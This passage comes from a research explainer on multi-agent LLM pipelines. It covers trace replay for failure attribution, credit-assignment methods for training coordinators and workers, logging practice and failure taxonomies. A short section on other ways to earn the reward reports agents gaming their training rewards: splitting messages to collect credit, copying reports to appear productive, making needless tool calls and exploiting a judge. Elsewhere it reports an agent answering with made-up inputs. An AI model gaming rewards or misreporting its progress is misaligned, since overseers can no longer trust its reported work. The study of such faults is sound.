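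Checking that restored copies match each other doesn't show that they match the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a test environment at 24 points and restored five copies from each. A fixed program, not a language model, then continued every copy. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when 5% of tool calls failed at random, and at 20 points when 20% failed.

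The saved state had left out the run's position in its sequence of random numbers, so every copy restarted from the same wrong place. Saving that position removed the differences. The final result was right in every case, so a developer who compared only results would have missed the fault. The experiment doesn't show whether such differences would change what a language model does.

Language models also add variation. Shah notes that commercial models can give different outputs for the same input even at the setting meant to remove randomness, although a model running alone on a local machine with a fixed random seed can repeat its output exactly. Shah's system, Causal Agent Replay, therefore reports how often a replayed model repeats its original action. It can sample an action again, force a different one, replace a tool's result, edit the context, or switch models from a chosen step onwards.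 It runs each change several times and reports the effect with a confidence interval.

Shah's Shapley values put numbers on the earlier case where worker C's footnote and the coordinator's oversight cause a failure only together. Suppose each happens 30% of the time when the program redraws that step. The run fails with probability 1 if both steps stay as recorded, 0.3 if the program redraws one of them, and 0.3² = 0.09 if it redraws both. Each step's share is the average of its effect when the other stays as recorded and when the other is redrawn:

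½ × [(1 − 0.3) + (0.3 − 0.09)] = 0.455

The two shares add up to 0.91, the full difference between keeping both steps and redrawing both. On an artificial run with the same structure, Shah's method estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about zero for an irrelevant third step. Shah has not tested the method on real tools with lasting side effects.

### How many reruns does it take?

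Five continuations of each version are too few to judge a single repair. If both versions succeed about half the time, the standard error of the difference is √(0.25/5 + 0.25/5), or about 32 percentage points. A developer would need about 48 continuations of each version to measure the effect to within 20 points with 95% confidence. Canale and Soulis get useful averages from five because they combine 62 failures, but their intervals still extend about 10 points on either side.

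Testing every step would take far more compute. The failed runs in ReplayRCA have 66 steps on average, so running five continuations with a change and five with a placebo at each step would mean 660 continuations. If the average continuation covers half the run, that equals 330 full runs to diagnose one failure. A pipeline would need even more compute, because each continuation may restart several workers.

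The practical solution is to have a model read the trace first and replay only the steps it flags. Chen and colleagues' model proposes up to three steps. For each one, a program edits the agent's input to steer it away from the suspected error, then checks the next three steps instead of finishing the run. This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%. Stopping early saves money and limits random variation, but it can't show whether the whole task would have succeeded.

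Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue in their proposal for a reporting standard that reading a finished trace can't establish what caused a failure. Their standard would require anyone who claims that an agent failed because of something in its history to rerun the agent with that part removed, replaced or attributed to someone else. They would also accept a less demanding method if its accuracy had been checked against such reruns. Researchers would have to report how closely an unchanged replay matches the original run, either step by step or in its range of results over many repetitions.

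Few studies come close to this standard. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failures. One model found a single paper that restored a run partway through and continued the same agent, and the other found three. The standard is reasonable for research but too demanding for everyday debugging.

### What to log

A developer can't recover most of this information after a run ends, so the pipeline has to record it from the start. TraceElephant's format covers what a model needs to read a trace, but replaying the run requires additional information.

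| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The full input to every model call | Shows whether an agent ignored a fact or never received it |
| Every output, with the agent's name and the step number | Shows who wrote what, and in what order |
| Each agent's prompt, tools and role, and the version of the code | Shows which agent had a duty to check |
| Every tool call, with its arguments, raw result and status | Separates a bad query from a bad source or a broken tool |
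| The model version, sampling settings and random seeds | Makes a rerun as close to the original as possible |
| Files, databases and the position in any random sequence before important steps | Lets a replay start from the right state |
| Why the run ended, including crashes, limits and content filters | Prevents agents from taking the blame for the program |

In a master-worker pipeline, the log should also link each brief to the worker that received it and each report to the synthesis that used it. When workers run in parallel, the order of the steps alone doesn't show which reports the coordinator had read before it wrote a given output.

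Developers don't have to rewrite their agents to collect most of this. Chen and colleagues route every model call through a small program that saves the request and response and passes both on unchanged. The program also records the tool calls it can detect. State outside the conversation, such as a database's contents, needs separate snapshots.

Storing every input in full can take a lot of space, because each input repeats most of the previous one. If each of 60 steps adds 1,000 tokens to the context, the inputs total 1.83 million tokens, although only 60,000 are new. A pipeline can save just the new text at each step, as long as it also records everything it shortened, summarised or removed. Otherwise a developer would reconstruct a context that the agent never had.

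Full logs may also contain private messages and business secrets. Chen and colleagues removed file paths and possible personal identifiers from their traces, then checked each trace by hand before publishing it. They also suggest replacing sensitive text with a hash, a short code computed from it. A hash can show that two agents received the same text, but not whether that text mentioned a lapsed certificate.

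## How is credit divided when the whole pipeline is trained?

Developers can also train the models in a pipeline to write better briefs, reports and final answers. Many multi-agent systems rely on written instructions instead, but Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that this was unlikely to last. Several groups have since trained coordinators and workers together.

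Methods for training the whole pipeline mostly use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and a program scores each attempt with a reward. Training then makes outputs from high-scoring attempts more likely and those from low-scoring attempts less likely.

In a pipeline, the reward usually depends on the final answer, and the simplest approach is to give every agent the same reward. This can penalize good work and reward bad work. Suppose worker C puts the lapsed certificate in the first line of its report, but the coordinator recommends the supplier anyway. Because the answer is wrong, training makes worker C's good report less likely. If worker B returns nothing useful in another run but the coordinator still reaches the right answer, training makes worker B's useless report more likely.

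### One reward for every agent

The usual training method for these pipelines is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. A program runs the pipeline several times on the same question and compares each result with the group's average. If run j earns the reward Rⱼ, its advantage is

Aⱼ = (Rⱼ − mean of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative one less likely. Suppose only the first of four runs gives the right answer. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so the first run has an advantage of about 1.73 and the others about −0.58. With a shared reward, the coordinator and all the workers in the first run get 1.73, whatever each of them did. If all four runs fail, every advantage is zero and the agents learn nothing, even if one of the runs included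 an excellent report.

These mistakes partly cancel over many runs, so a shared reward can still be higher for the better report on average. Suppose the pipeline picks the right supplier 60% of the time when worker C puts the certificate first and 40% of the time when it uses a footnote, and that worker C does each equally often. The better report then earns 0.1 more than the average reward of 0.5. But the reward in any single run is 0.5 above or below that average, so it takes about 25 runs for the noise to shrink to 0.1 (0.5 ÷ √25). Longer runs with more agents increase the number needed, because one result has to guide more decisions.

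A shared reward can make a pipeline perform worse than it would without reinforcement learning. In *From Delegation to Coordination*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a research pipeline in which one model acts as both coordinator and workers. With a shared reward, the percentage of reports that a judging model rated helpful fell from 27.1% to 21.2%, and accuracy on BrowseComp fell from 72.5% to 71.0%.

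### What would the team achieve without this worker?

One alternative is the difference reward, which is the team's result minus its result without agent i:

Dᵢ = v(whole team) − v(team without i)

Suppose a fixed coordinator succeeds 80% of the time with workers A and B, 50% with A alone, 30% with B alone and 10% with neither. A worker's difference reward is the success rate with both workers minus the rate without that worker, so A gets 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and B gets 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. These add up to 0.8, but the workers raised the success rate by 0.7, from 0.1 to 0.8. The sum is too high because part of the improvement depends on having both workers, and that part is counted in both rewards.

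The Shapley value, which Shah used to divide blame for a single failed run, avoids this. It is the average of what a worker adds to the team when the workers join one at a time, taken over every possible order.

| Order | What A adds | What B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A joins first | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
| B joins first | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.45 | 0.25 |

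The two values add up to 0.7, exactly what the workers contributed. For n workers, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every group S of workers that doesn't include i, and |S| is the size of the group. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

The two measures differ most when workers duplicate each other. Suppose A and B both look up the certificate, and the coordinator succeeds 80% of the time with one or both reports and 10% with neither. Each worker's Shapley value is 0.35, but its difference reward is zero because the other's report would have been enough. Training on difference rewards could therefore discourage the double-checking that protects a pipeline from a single bad report.

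The drawback of the Shapley value is the number of runs it requires. With n workers there are 2ⁿ possible groups, so ten workers make 1,024 groups. If the developer runs each group ten times to estimate its success rate, one training question takes more than 10,000 runs. Sampling some of the possible orders reduces this number. Leaving out one worker at a time needs only n extra runs, but that is the difference reward again, with the same problems.

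### SHARP: hiding one worker's report

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) takes the cheaper route in a system called SHARP. The "S" stands for "Shapley-based", but SHARP actually calculates a difference reward. A program hides one worker's report, has the coordinator answer again, and compares the two results. Each worker's total reward is

0.9 × (is the answer right?) + 0.9 × (worker's credit) + 0.1 × (share of valid tool calls)

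The first term is the same for every agent. A worker's credit is 1 if the answer is right only with its report, −1 if the answer is right only without it, and 0 otherwise. The coordinator's credit is based on the average of its workers' positive credits. A worker can earn four different rewards, ignoring the small tool term.

| Answer with the report | Answer without it | Credit | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
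| Right | Wrong | 1 | 1.8 |
| Right | Right | 0 | 0.9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | −1 | −0.9 |

This distinguishes useful workers from idle ones when the pipeline succeeds. It is much less informative when the pipeline fails, because no worker can then get positive credit. If the coordinator ignores worker C's warning, the answer is wrong with or without the warning, so worker C gets the same credit as a worker that did nothing.

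SHARP also depends on a correct answer key. One example question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker correctly reported that formal parties did not yet exist. The paper classes this worker as harmful, which by its definition means that the scoring program accepted the answer only when the worker's report was left out.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,975 questions from MuSiQue, a test that requires combining several facts, and evaluated it on held-out MuSiQue questions and three other tests. The abstract reports improvements of 23.66% over single agents and 14.05% over other multi-agent systems, both relative to the average score of several baselines, some of them untrained. The best comparison is with MATPO, which trains a similar pipeline with a shared reward. SHARP averaged 32.56 and MATPO 30.81, a difference of 1.75 points. The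 largest gain was on MuSiQue, from 47.00 to 50.76, or seven to eight of its 200 test questions.

The coordinator and the workers both seemed to need credit. On MuSiQue, the score rose to 47.60 when only the coordinator received credit and to 48.00 when only the workers did. The extra reruns nearly doubled the training time per batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds, but the trained pipeline used about 9% fewer tokens per question.

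Even after training, only 13.0% of workers had positive credit and 4.4% had negative credit. For the other 83%, hiding the worker's report made no difference. *Who Deserves the Reward?* suggests that much of these workers' output could be redundant. But the 83% also includes good reports in runs that failed for other reasons, so it is a poor guide to how many workers a pipeline needs.

Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, had already proposed treating failures separately from successes. After a success, their method would calculate full Shapley values. To test the team with an agent missing, a program would replay the recorded run up to that agent's first turn, then let the others continue while the agent returned nothing or a default output. A judging model would then divide each agent's credit among its messages, so that redundant messages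 earned less than useful ones.

After a failure, the method would find the first error, penalise that step, and reward later attempts to repair it. This improves on an existing method for single agents, which marks every step after the first error as invalid. In a pipeline, that would punish a checker for trying to fix a worker's mistake. Yang and colleagues ran no experiments. Their method needs accurate failure attribution, which is not yet available for natural failures, so training would often penalise the wrong message.

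### C3: changing one message

Removing a worker takes away its information and leaves a gap where the coordinator would normally find a report. The experiments with failed tools showed that such a gap can lead a model to invent something, so the drop in performance combines the value of the report with the harm done by the gap. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Trace Is the State* that more reruns don't remove this kind of bias. The bias doesn't change the ranking of different messages that an agent might send at one step, but it can distort comparisons between agents.

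Their method, C3, replaces a message with other messages the same agent might have written. A program restores the run to the point just before the message, has the agent write several versions, and lets the rest of the pipeline finish a few times from each one. The credit for version j is

Âⱼ = Q̂ⱼ − average result of the other versions

where Q̂ⱼ is the average result after version j. Suppose worker C writes four versions of its report, and the pipeline finishes four times from each. The version with the warning in its first line leads to three right answers, while the other three lead to one, one and none. The first version's credit is 3/4 − 2/12, or about 0.58. Because the credit comes from several continuations, worker C can earn it even if the coordinator happened to ignore the warning in the original run.

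As with any replay, the program has to restore everything that could affect what happens next. Chen and colleagues call the resulting credit "exact", meaning that it has no systematic bias, though it can still be noisy.

The noise was manageable with two agents, one of which wrote a plan for a mathematics problem while the other solved it. C3 ran each version of a message four times, and its rankings had a correlation of 0.69 with rankings based on 16 fresh runs. Rankings from two sets of 16 runs had a correlation of 0.73 with each other. The correlation was only 0.29 for a critic, a model trained to predict the result without running the rest of the pipeline.

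C3 also trained this pair of agents better than a shared reward did. On the MATH500 test, the pair solved 82.8% of problems after training with C3, 74.5% with a shared group reward and 69.3% with a critic. On two tests where scores were already above 90%, C3 and the shared reward differed by at most 0.2 points. These results come from a setup that limited the models' output to 512 tokens. With a limit of 2,048 tokens and a partly different set of tests, C3 improved on the untrained model by an average of only 2.26 points. Some of C3's larger advantage at 512 tokens may therefore come from learning to finish within that limit.

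Credit is harder to assign reliably in longer pipelines. To test this, Chen and colleagues split the reruns for each message into two halves and checked whether both halves ranked the versions in the same order. For the first message in the run, the correlation between the halves was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 in a chain of five and 0.01 in a chain of ten. It was 0.28 with a planner, two parallel solvers and an agent that combined their results, which is the layout closest to a master-worker pipeline.

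The main reason is that the first message in the ten-agent chain had very little influence on the final result. The true values of its different versions had a variance of about 0.003, while the noise after four runs had a variance of 0.049. Reducing the noise variance to 0.003 would take about 65 runs of each version (4 × 0.049 ÷ 0.003), or about 260 runs to assess one message with four versions. A developer would do better to use reruns on messages that are likely to matter, such as the final synthesis or a report with a decisive warning.

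In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested an alternative that needs less computation, in which agents evaluate themselves and each other but the verified result still counts most. They also tested credit based on what happens when an agent is removed. Individual credit often helped their two-agent teams, but the gains varied across models and datasets.

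### Judging the reports

A judging model can also assess each worker's report without any reruns. Wu and colleagues give the judge the question, the right answer, the worker's brief, its report and excerpts from its searches. The judge doesn't see the pipeline's final answer, so it can't mark a report as good just because the run succeeded. It labels a report helpful if the report gives evidence for something useful, such as a reason to rule out a plausible wrong answer. It labels a report harmful if the report makes a confident, seriously misleading claim. All other reports are neutral, including those that guess correctly without evidence.

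The labels then filter the shared advantage A:

- A helpful report gets A if it is positive and zero if it is negative.
- A harmful report gets A if it is negative and zero if it is positive.
- A neutral report gets A unchanged.

If the coordinator ignores worker C's warning, worker C now gets zero instead of a penalty. A zero doesn't reinforce the good report, so worker C still learns to write such reports only from successful runs.

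Wu and colleagues compared this method with two others on BrowseComp, starting from the same model each time. The last column estimates how long a question takes if workers run in parallel. It adds the coordinator's tool calls to the highest number of calls made by any single worker in each group.

| Training | Accuracy | Helpful reports | Harmful reports | Steps per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
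| Before reinforcement learning | 72.5% | 27.1% | 12.9% | 403 |
| Coordinator only | 70.4% | 27.4% | 11.2% | 422 |
| Both roles, shared reward | 71.0% | 21.2% | 13.8% | 323 |
| Both roles, filtered reward | 73.5% | 31.5% | 9.9% | 244 |

This is the most relevant test of credit assignment for master-worker pipelines, because it changes how workers are rewarded in a realistic research task. The model trained with the filtered reward scored 2.5 points higher than the one trained with the shared reward and used 24.5% fewer steps. But it scored only one point higher than the starting model, and each method has a single score, so that gain could be due to chance. The report ratings are weaker evidence, since they come from the same judge that guided the training. The method also needs questions with known answers, so a company couldn't use it directly on open-ended requests.

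Training only the coordinator lowered accuracy here but raised it in the DynaFlow experiment described earlier. The tasks, models and training methods all differed, so these results don't show whether training both roles is generally better.

### Coordinators that stop delegating

A coordinator may also learn to do all the work itself. Delegation often brings no benefit at first. One of the untrained models in Wu and colleagues' study scored 59.0% on BrowseComp alone and 58.0% with workers. Without an early benefit, the coordinator may delegate less and less, leaving it few examples of successful delegation to learn from. After training with the filtered reward, the same model scored 66.5% alone and 73.5% with workers, a gain it would have missed if it had stopped delegating early.

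Kimi's developers at the Chinese company Moonshot call this failure "serial collapse". Their response was a staged reward for the coordinator of Agent Swarm, a system that *Kimi K2.5* (2026) introduced and that can run up to 100 workers. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, the May 2026 survey, gives the formula:

r = r_perf + λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish

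The first term rewards the quality of the result. The second rewards parallel work, which encourages the coordinator to delegate before it can do so well. But the coordinator could earn that reward by starting workers that do nothing useful, so the third term rewards it when its workers finish their tasks. Training gradually reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, leaving only the reward for the result.

Moonshot also kept the workers fixed while it trained the coordinator, which avoids dividing credit among the workers but prevents them from improving. The public material doesn't give the schedule for reducing the two extra rewards, so other researchers can't reproduce the method exactly. The schedule probably matters, because the coordinator could return to working alone if the rewards disappear before it has learned to delegate well.

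Starting many workers doesn't necessarily save much time. Suppose a coordinator makes 10 tool calls and three workers make 20 each. The total is 70 calls, but running the workers in parallel reduces the longest path to 30. If one worker instead makes 50 calls and the other two make 5 each, the total is still 70, but the longest path is 60. In *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of models as coordinators, Kimi K2.5 ran the most workers at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer.

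Judging whether the coordinator was right to start a worker also requires knowing what would have happened if it had continued alone from the same point, which a recorded run doesn't show. *E³-Orch* (2026) branches the run at the coordinator's decisions and compares the alternatives. It rewards good results and well-formed plans, and penalises cost. Like Moonshot, it trains only the coordinator.

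### Other ways to earn the reward

The survey describes several other faults that can appear in training. For example, with a shared reward, a coordinator may send nearly every task to one worker that is only slightly better than the rest. The other workers then add expense but little variety. The survey found no general solution.

Agents may also write more or longer messages if a judge rewards each message separately. In the supplier case, worker C could split its safety findings into ten messages and earn credit for each, while making the certificate harder to find. One debate system avoids this by rewarding messages for resolving a disagreement instead of for their length. A coordinator may also copy workers' reports into its own notes to appear to make progress. Rewarding successful tool calls can encourage unnecessary ones. SHARP limits that risk by giving tool calls a weight of only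 0.1 and scoring the share of valid calls, so making more calls doesn't raise the reward.

A judge from the same model family as the agents can become less useful as training continues, because both may drift towards the same mistakes. Wu and colleagues used a judge from a different family, which probably helps, but an agent can still learn to exploit a separate judge's preferences. Rewarding agents by checking the final answer against a known result is safer. This is a good reason to use a judge only to filter that reward, as Wu and colleagues do, and not to replace it.

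### Learning when to stop

The survey, which had collected 84 works by May 4, 2026, also found no method that explicitly trains a coordinator to decide when to stop. The systems it covered stopped when an outside check confirmed the answer or when they reached a step limit.

*Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) trains a stopping decision, but in a separate module added after the coordinator's own training. The researchers run the trained coordinator's complete plans on the training questions. At each point in a run, they compare the partial result with what the remaining agents would add. A small controller learns from these records to predict whether stopping would save time without losing accuracy. Its predictions are based on how far the run has progressed, how much the agents agree, and how difficult the question seems.

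A coordinator that chooses when to give its final answer also gets some indirect training in when to stop. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the filtered reward cut the steps per question from 403 to 244, though it didn't reward speed. But a reward based only on the answer can't discourage harmless extra work, because a right answer scores the same after 50 steps as after 300.

Directly training the coordinator to decide whether to continue would require a reward that subtracts a penalty for each extra round of research. Suppose the penalty is 3% of the reward for a right answer. If another round would raise the chance of a right answer from 80% to 82%, the coordinator should stop. It should continue if the missing information is a certificate that could rule out the recommended supplier, since another round might then raise the chance from 50% to 80%.

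## How common are these failures, and would a single agent avoid them?

Training a pipeline is expensive, and most other remedies also add cost. Whether they are worth it depends on how often pipelines fail in these ways and whether a single agent could do the same work without these failures.

### Failures in 1,642 traces

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 traces from seven open-source frameworks for programming, mathematics and general tasks. Failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7% across the frameworks.

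Six experts read 150 of the traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each. They started without a list of categories and identified 14 types of failure, which make up the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Three annotators then labelled small batches and refined the definitions until they agreed closely (kappa of 0.88). OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full set. In a test against the experts' labels, it found 77% of the failures they had marked, and 83% of its labels matched theirs.

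These are the types closest to the failures of a master-worker pipeline:

| Type of failure | Share of all failures found |
|---|---|
| Repeating a step | 15.7% |
| Checking the result incorrectly | 9.1% |
| Checking too little or not at all | 8.2% |
| Assuming something instead of asking | 6.8% |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| Withholding information another agent needs | 0.85% |

The shares for all 14 types add up to 100%, so each is a percentage of failures rather than of runs. Repetition and weak checking make up a third of the failures. Withheld and ignored information together make up less than 3%.

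That last figure is probably too low. A repeated step is easy to see in a trace, but a reader notices a missing fact only by remembering that another agent had it, perhaps thousands of lines earlier. In one AppWorld run, a worker handling a phone app didn't tell its supervisor what format the usernames had to take, the supervisor didn't ask, and the supervisor's logins kept failing. The failed logins are easier to see than the missing information that caused them. In AGENTCOLLABBENCH, where a program checked for a known string, the merging agent dropped it in about a quarter of runs.

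The models are also old. GPT-4o produced over 700 of the traces, and most of the others came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and small open-weight models. Current models would fail less often on the same tasks, and perhaps in different ways.

A common failure isn't necessarily a damaging one. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the MAST labels to successful and failed runs of its own agents. With Gemini 3 Flash, the agents repeated steps in 71% of failed runs and 59% of successful ones, so some repetition may be a normal part of exploring a problem. Incorrect checking differed much more between the two groups, appearing in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. Part of that gap probably comes from how the label is defined, because a check that passes a wrong answer counts as incorrect.

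### Failures in 3,211 debates

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) had teams of three to seven agents debate questions in medicine, finance, ethics, programming and other fields. Each agent answered alone, then read the others' answers and could revise its own, usually for up to five rounds. Of 7,300 debates, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer. The researchers analysed the 3,211 of these that lasted more than one round.

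A small model, GPT-5.4 nano, did most of the labelling, and one debate could have several labels. In 300 debates (9.3%), an agent had relevant evidence or a tool result, but the group ignored it or never received it. In 494 (15.4%), the group ignored a useful correction or warning. A separate label for poor information sharing applied to only 29 debates. In 219 (6.8%), the final step chose or combined the agents' answers wrongly.

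The study also labels 42.9% of the debates as failures of the moderator or hierarchy. Most of these debates got the label because the group kept changing direction, which can happen without any mistake by the moderator, so the figure doesn't measure how often the moderator chose badly.

To see which errors matter, Pitre and colleagues also labelled 500 debates that ended with the right answer, and found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Errors in using tools or evidence were about equally common in successful debates (39%) and failed ones (38%), so the 300 cases of unused evidence did not necessarily all cause failures. The biggest difference was in how often the group held on to a wrong interpretation after someone offered a correction, which happened in 8% of successful debates and 60% of failed ones. Some of this difference may come from the labelling, because the labelling model was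 told that the failed debates had failed but wasn't told the outcome of the others.

Access to evidence made far more difference than how the team was organised. On questions that require combining several facts, letting agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the team from three to seven agents brought no significant improvement. Adding a supervisor made the answers less likely to swing back and forth, but didn't reduce failures overall.

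The agents in these debates were mostly peers answering the same question, and they ran on open-weight models, some very small. The percentages may therefore not apply to pipelines, where workers usually do different parts of a task.

### Why these shares are not failure rates

Suppose two pipelines each omit a decisive fact in 4 of every 100 runs. The first has 16 other failures per 100 runs, so omissions make up 20% of its failures. The second often gets stuck in loops and has 76 other failures, so omissions make up only 5%. A developer who looked only at these shares would wrongly think that the first pipeline omits decisive facts more often.

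When researchers pool traces from several systems, each failure type's share also depends on how many traces come from each system, because each has its own weaknesses. On the same kind of programming task, for example, MetaGPT had 60% to 68% fewer design and coordination failures than ChatDev but 1.56 times as many checking failures. More than a third of the MAST traces come from one system for solving mathematics problems, and only about one in eight comes from Magentic-One, which has a coordinator and workers.

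The categories also reflect the systems that researchers studied. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), a taxonomy for agents with private information, points out that the systems behind MAST shared a coordinator and a workspace. It argues that some MAST types, including step repetition, do not arise when each agent has its own context. That claim seems too strong for master-worker pipelines, since Yao's workers repeated library searches because they couldn't see what earlier workers had looked up. But the taxonomy has a useful name for one failure in the supplier case, "delegation without integration", where an agent hands out work and then doesn't use the result.

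Pitre and colleagues' percentages are also limited because they cover only failed debates. To estimate how often its pipeline omits facts, a company would have to check a random sample of all its runs, including those that seemed to succeed. The supplier recommendation would probably have been counted as a success until somebody looked up the certificate.

### One agent against a coordinator with workers

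*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the design closest to a master-worker pipeline, a coordinator directs workers that cannot exchange messages with each other. Every design had the same tools and task prompts, and the single agent got more rounds to make up for a team's parallel work.

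| Task | Single agent | Coordinator with workers | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| Workplace tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

The middle rows show little difference. The software and command-line tests used only 20 tasks for each combination of model and design, so small gaps there are weak evidence of a real difference. The average change across all four team designs and all six tests was −0.3%, but this average is of little use because individual results ranged from −70% to +81%.

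The financial questions divided well because the workers' findings did not depend on each other. One worker could read regulatory news while another went through company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations, and the coordinator then combined their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a stone wall in three steps, by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the wall. The coordinator divided this task among three workers, although only the third did anything necessary. It assigned the first to the recipe, which took a single lookup, and the second to the inventory, which every agent could already see.

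It isn't clear how closely the budgets matched in practice. Kim and colleagues set equal limits on total iterations, but they report that teams with a coordinator needed nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent to reach the same performance. Some of the gain in financial analysis could therefore come from extra computation, though that would less easily explain the losses on other tasks.

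They also estimate that adding agents tends to stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The table partly supports this. With a coordinator, performance fell on all three tasks above that level, though the loss on workplace tasks was tiny. But of the three tasks below it, only financial analysis clearly improved. A low score may leave room for improvement, but workers can help only if the task divides into independent parts.

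### Does a coordinator contain errors?

According to Kim and colleagues, workers without a coordinator amplified errors 17.2 times, while those with one amplified them 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from the tokens in each trace, how much extra work resulted from coordination failures. They do not mean that pipelines with a coordinator make 4.4 times as many mistakes as a single agent.

The more natural measure is the failure rate of the team divided by the failure rate of a single agent. Kim and colleagues put this at roughly 1.1 to 1.3 for teams. For teams with a coordinator, the averages from the table above give an even lower ratio:

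(100% − 43.9%) ÷ (100% − 45.5%) ≈ 1.03

The 17.2 figure also comes from a deliberately basic design, in which a program joined the workers' outputs without comparing them. Any step that looked for contradictions might have helped. Error amplification had no significant relationship with success after the researchers accounted for other differences between the designs, such as efficiency. A coordinator may well catch some errors, but this experiment is weak evidence that catching them makes a team succeed.

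### Single agents lose facts too

A single agent writes no briefs and receives no reports, so it can't lose information in them. This is a real advantage, since a field name was lost this way in Srivastava and colleagues' experiment. But a single agent still has to find the right facts and use them in its answer.

Ajenifujah, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents*, tested this on data from a welding process. The agent had to call an existing program that estimated how worn the welding tool was in each cycle, and answer questions such as which of eight cycles showed the most wear. The researchers calculated the correct answers from the same program's output, so any mistake had to come from the agent.

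The six models scored between 39% and 100%. Ajenifujah and colleagues examined the traces of 72 attempts, 15 of which failed. In ten of the failures, the agent never looked up the cycle that decided the answer. In four, it retrieved the winning value but still named the first cycle on the list. In the last, it kept calling a tool with made-up inputs, received error messages, and answered anyway.

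The four cases resemble an omission in synthesis, because the agent had the decisive fact in its context but ignored it in its answer. All four came from GPT-4.1 or its smaller version, and were partly caused by how the tools worked. Each reading applied to whichever cycle the agent had loaded last, and in these runs the agent had loaded all eight cycles before reading any. When the researchers allowed only one tool call per turn, GPT-4.1's score rose from 25 correct answers out of 60 to all 60. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 answered everything correctly in the main test without this limit.

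A pipeline with one worker per cycle would probably avoid confusing the cycles, but its coordinator would still have to compare eight reports and could name the wrong one. For these questions, a short script would be better than either design, since it gives the exact answer every time.

A single agent avoids handoffs, but it can still repeat steps, accept its own bad work and invent missing values, as the experiments on feedback and failed tools showed. It also loses some protection, because no second agent with a fresh context reads the answer.

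### When are workers worth their cost?

Anthropic advises developers to start with one agent and add others only when there is evidence that they help. It has seen teams spend months building elaborate multi-agent systems and then find that better instructions for a single agent worked just as well. Since a multi-agent system uses several times as many tokens, it isn't worth using if it only matches a single agent's results.

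Anthropic still sees good reasons to use workers. They can keep contexts separate, search in parallel and specialise. Specialising can help when an agent has so many tools, often 20 or more, that it struggles to choose between them. But it may be better to first try a search function that loads only the tools the agent needs, which can cut token use by up to 85%. For long tasks, a program that compresses the agent's history can also delay the need for workers.

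A separate checker is often worth keeping even when the rest of the pipeline becomes one agent. It can run tests on the finished work without knowing how another agent produced it, so little information can be lost in the handoff. Anthropic notes that stronger coordinators can increasingly judge workers' output themselves, but still recommends a separate checker when the check needs special tools or must happen every time.

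Running workers on a cheaper model can also save money. On BrowseComp, a pipeline with Claude Fable 5 as coordinator and Claude Sonnet 5 as workers achieved 96% of the score of Fable 5 alone at 46% of the cost, according to Anthropic figures reported by the technology news site The Decoder. The unofficial Claude blog claudefa.st gives the underlying numbers as 86.8% accuracy at $18.53 per problem for the pipeline and 90.8% at $40.56 for Fable 5 alone, or about $21 per correct answer with workers and $45 without them.

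The saving depends on how much there is to read. Each of those problems required about 31 million tokens of reading, most of which the cheaper model could do. In tests by Lance Martin of Anthropic, described in the weblog, the same approach lost to Fable 5 working alone on an easier set that needed only about 0.37 million tokens per problem. With so little reading to hand over, the coordinator's own work probably made up too much of the cost.

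For the supplier company, this suggests using one agent to compare three suppliers with short files. If the company has hundreds of suppliers with long safety records, cheaper workers could each read one supplier's records.

### Do stronger models solve the problem?

Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models alone will not be enough, because many failures come from the system's design. When they added a check of the overall goal to ChatDev, without changing the model, its task success rose by a reported 15.6%. This shows that design matters, but a much stronger model might not have needed the extra check.

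Later evidence is mixed. In Anthropic's hidden-profile test, the strongest model's groups did best but still fell short of a single agent. Another experiment from the same August 2026 post shows how an apparent improvement in coordination can be misleading. Anthropic gave teams of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the team shared a forum and a code repository. To change the game, an agent submitted a pull request, a proposed set of changes that has to be merged into the main version.

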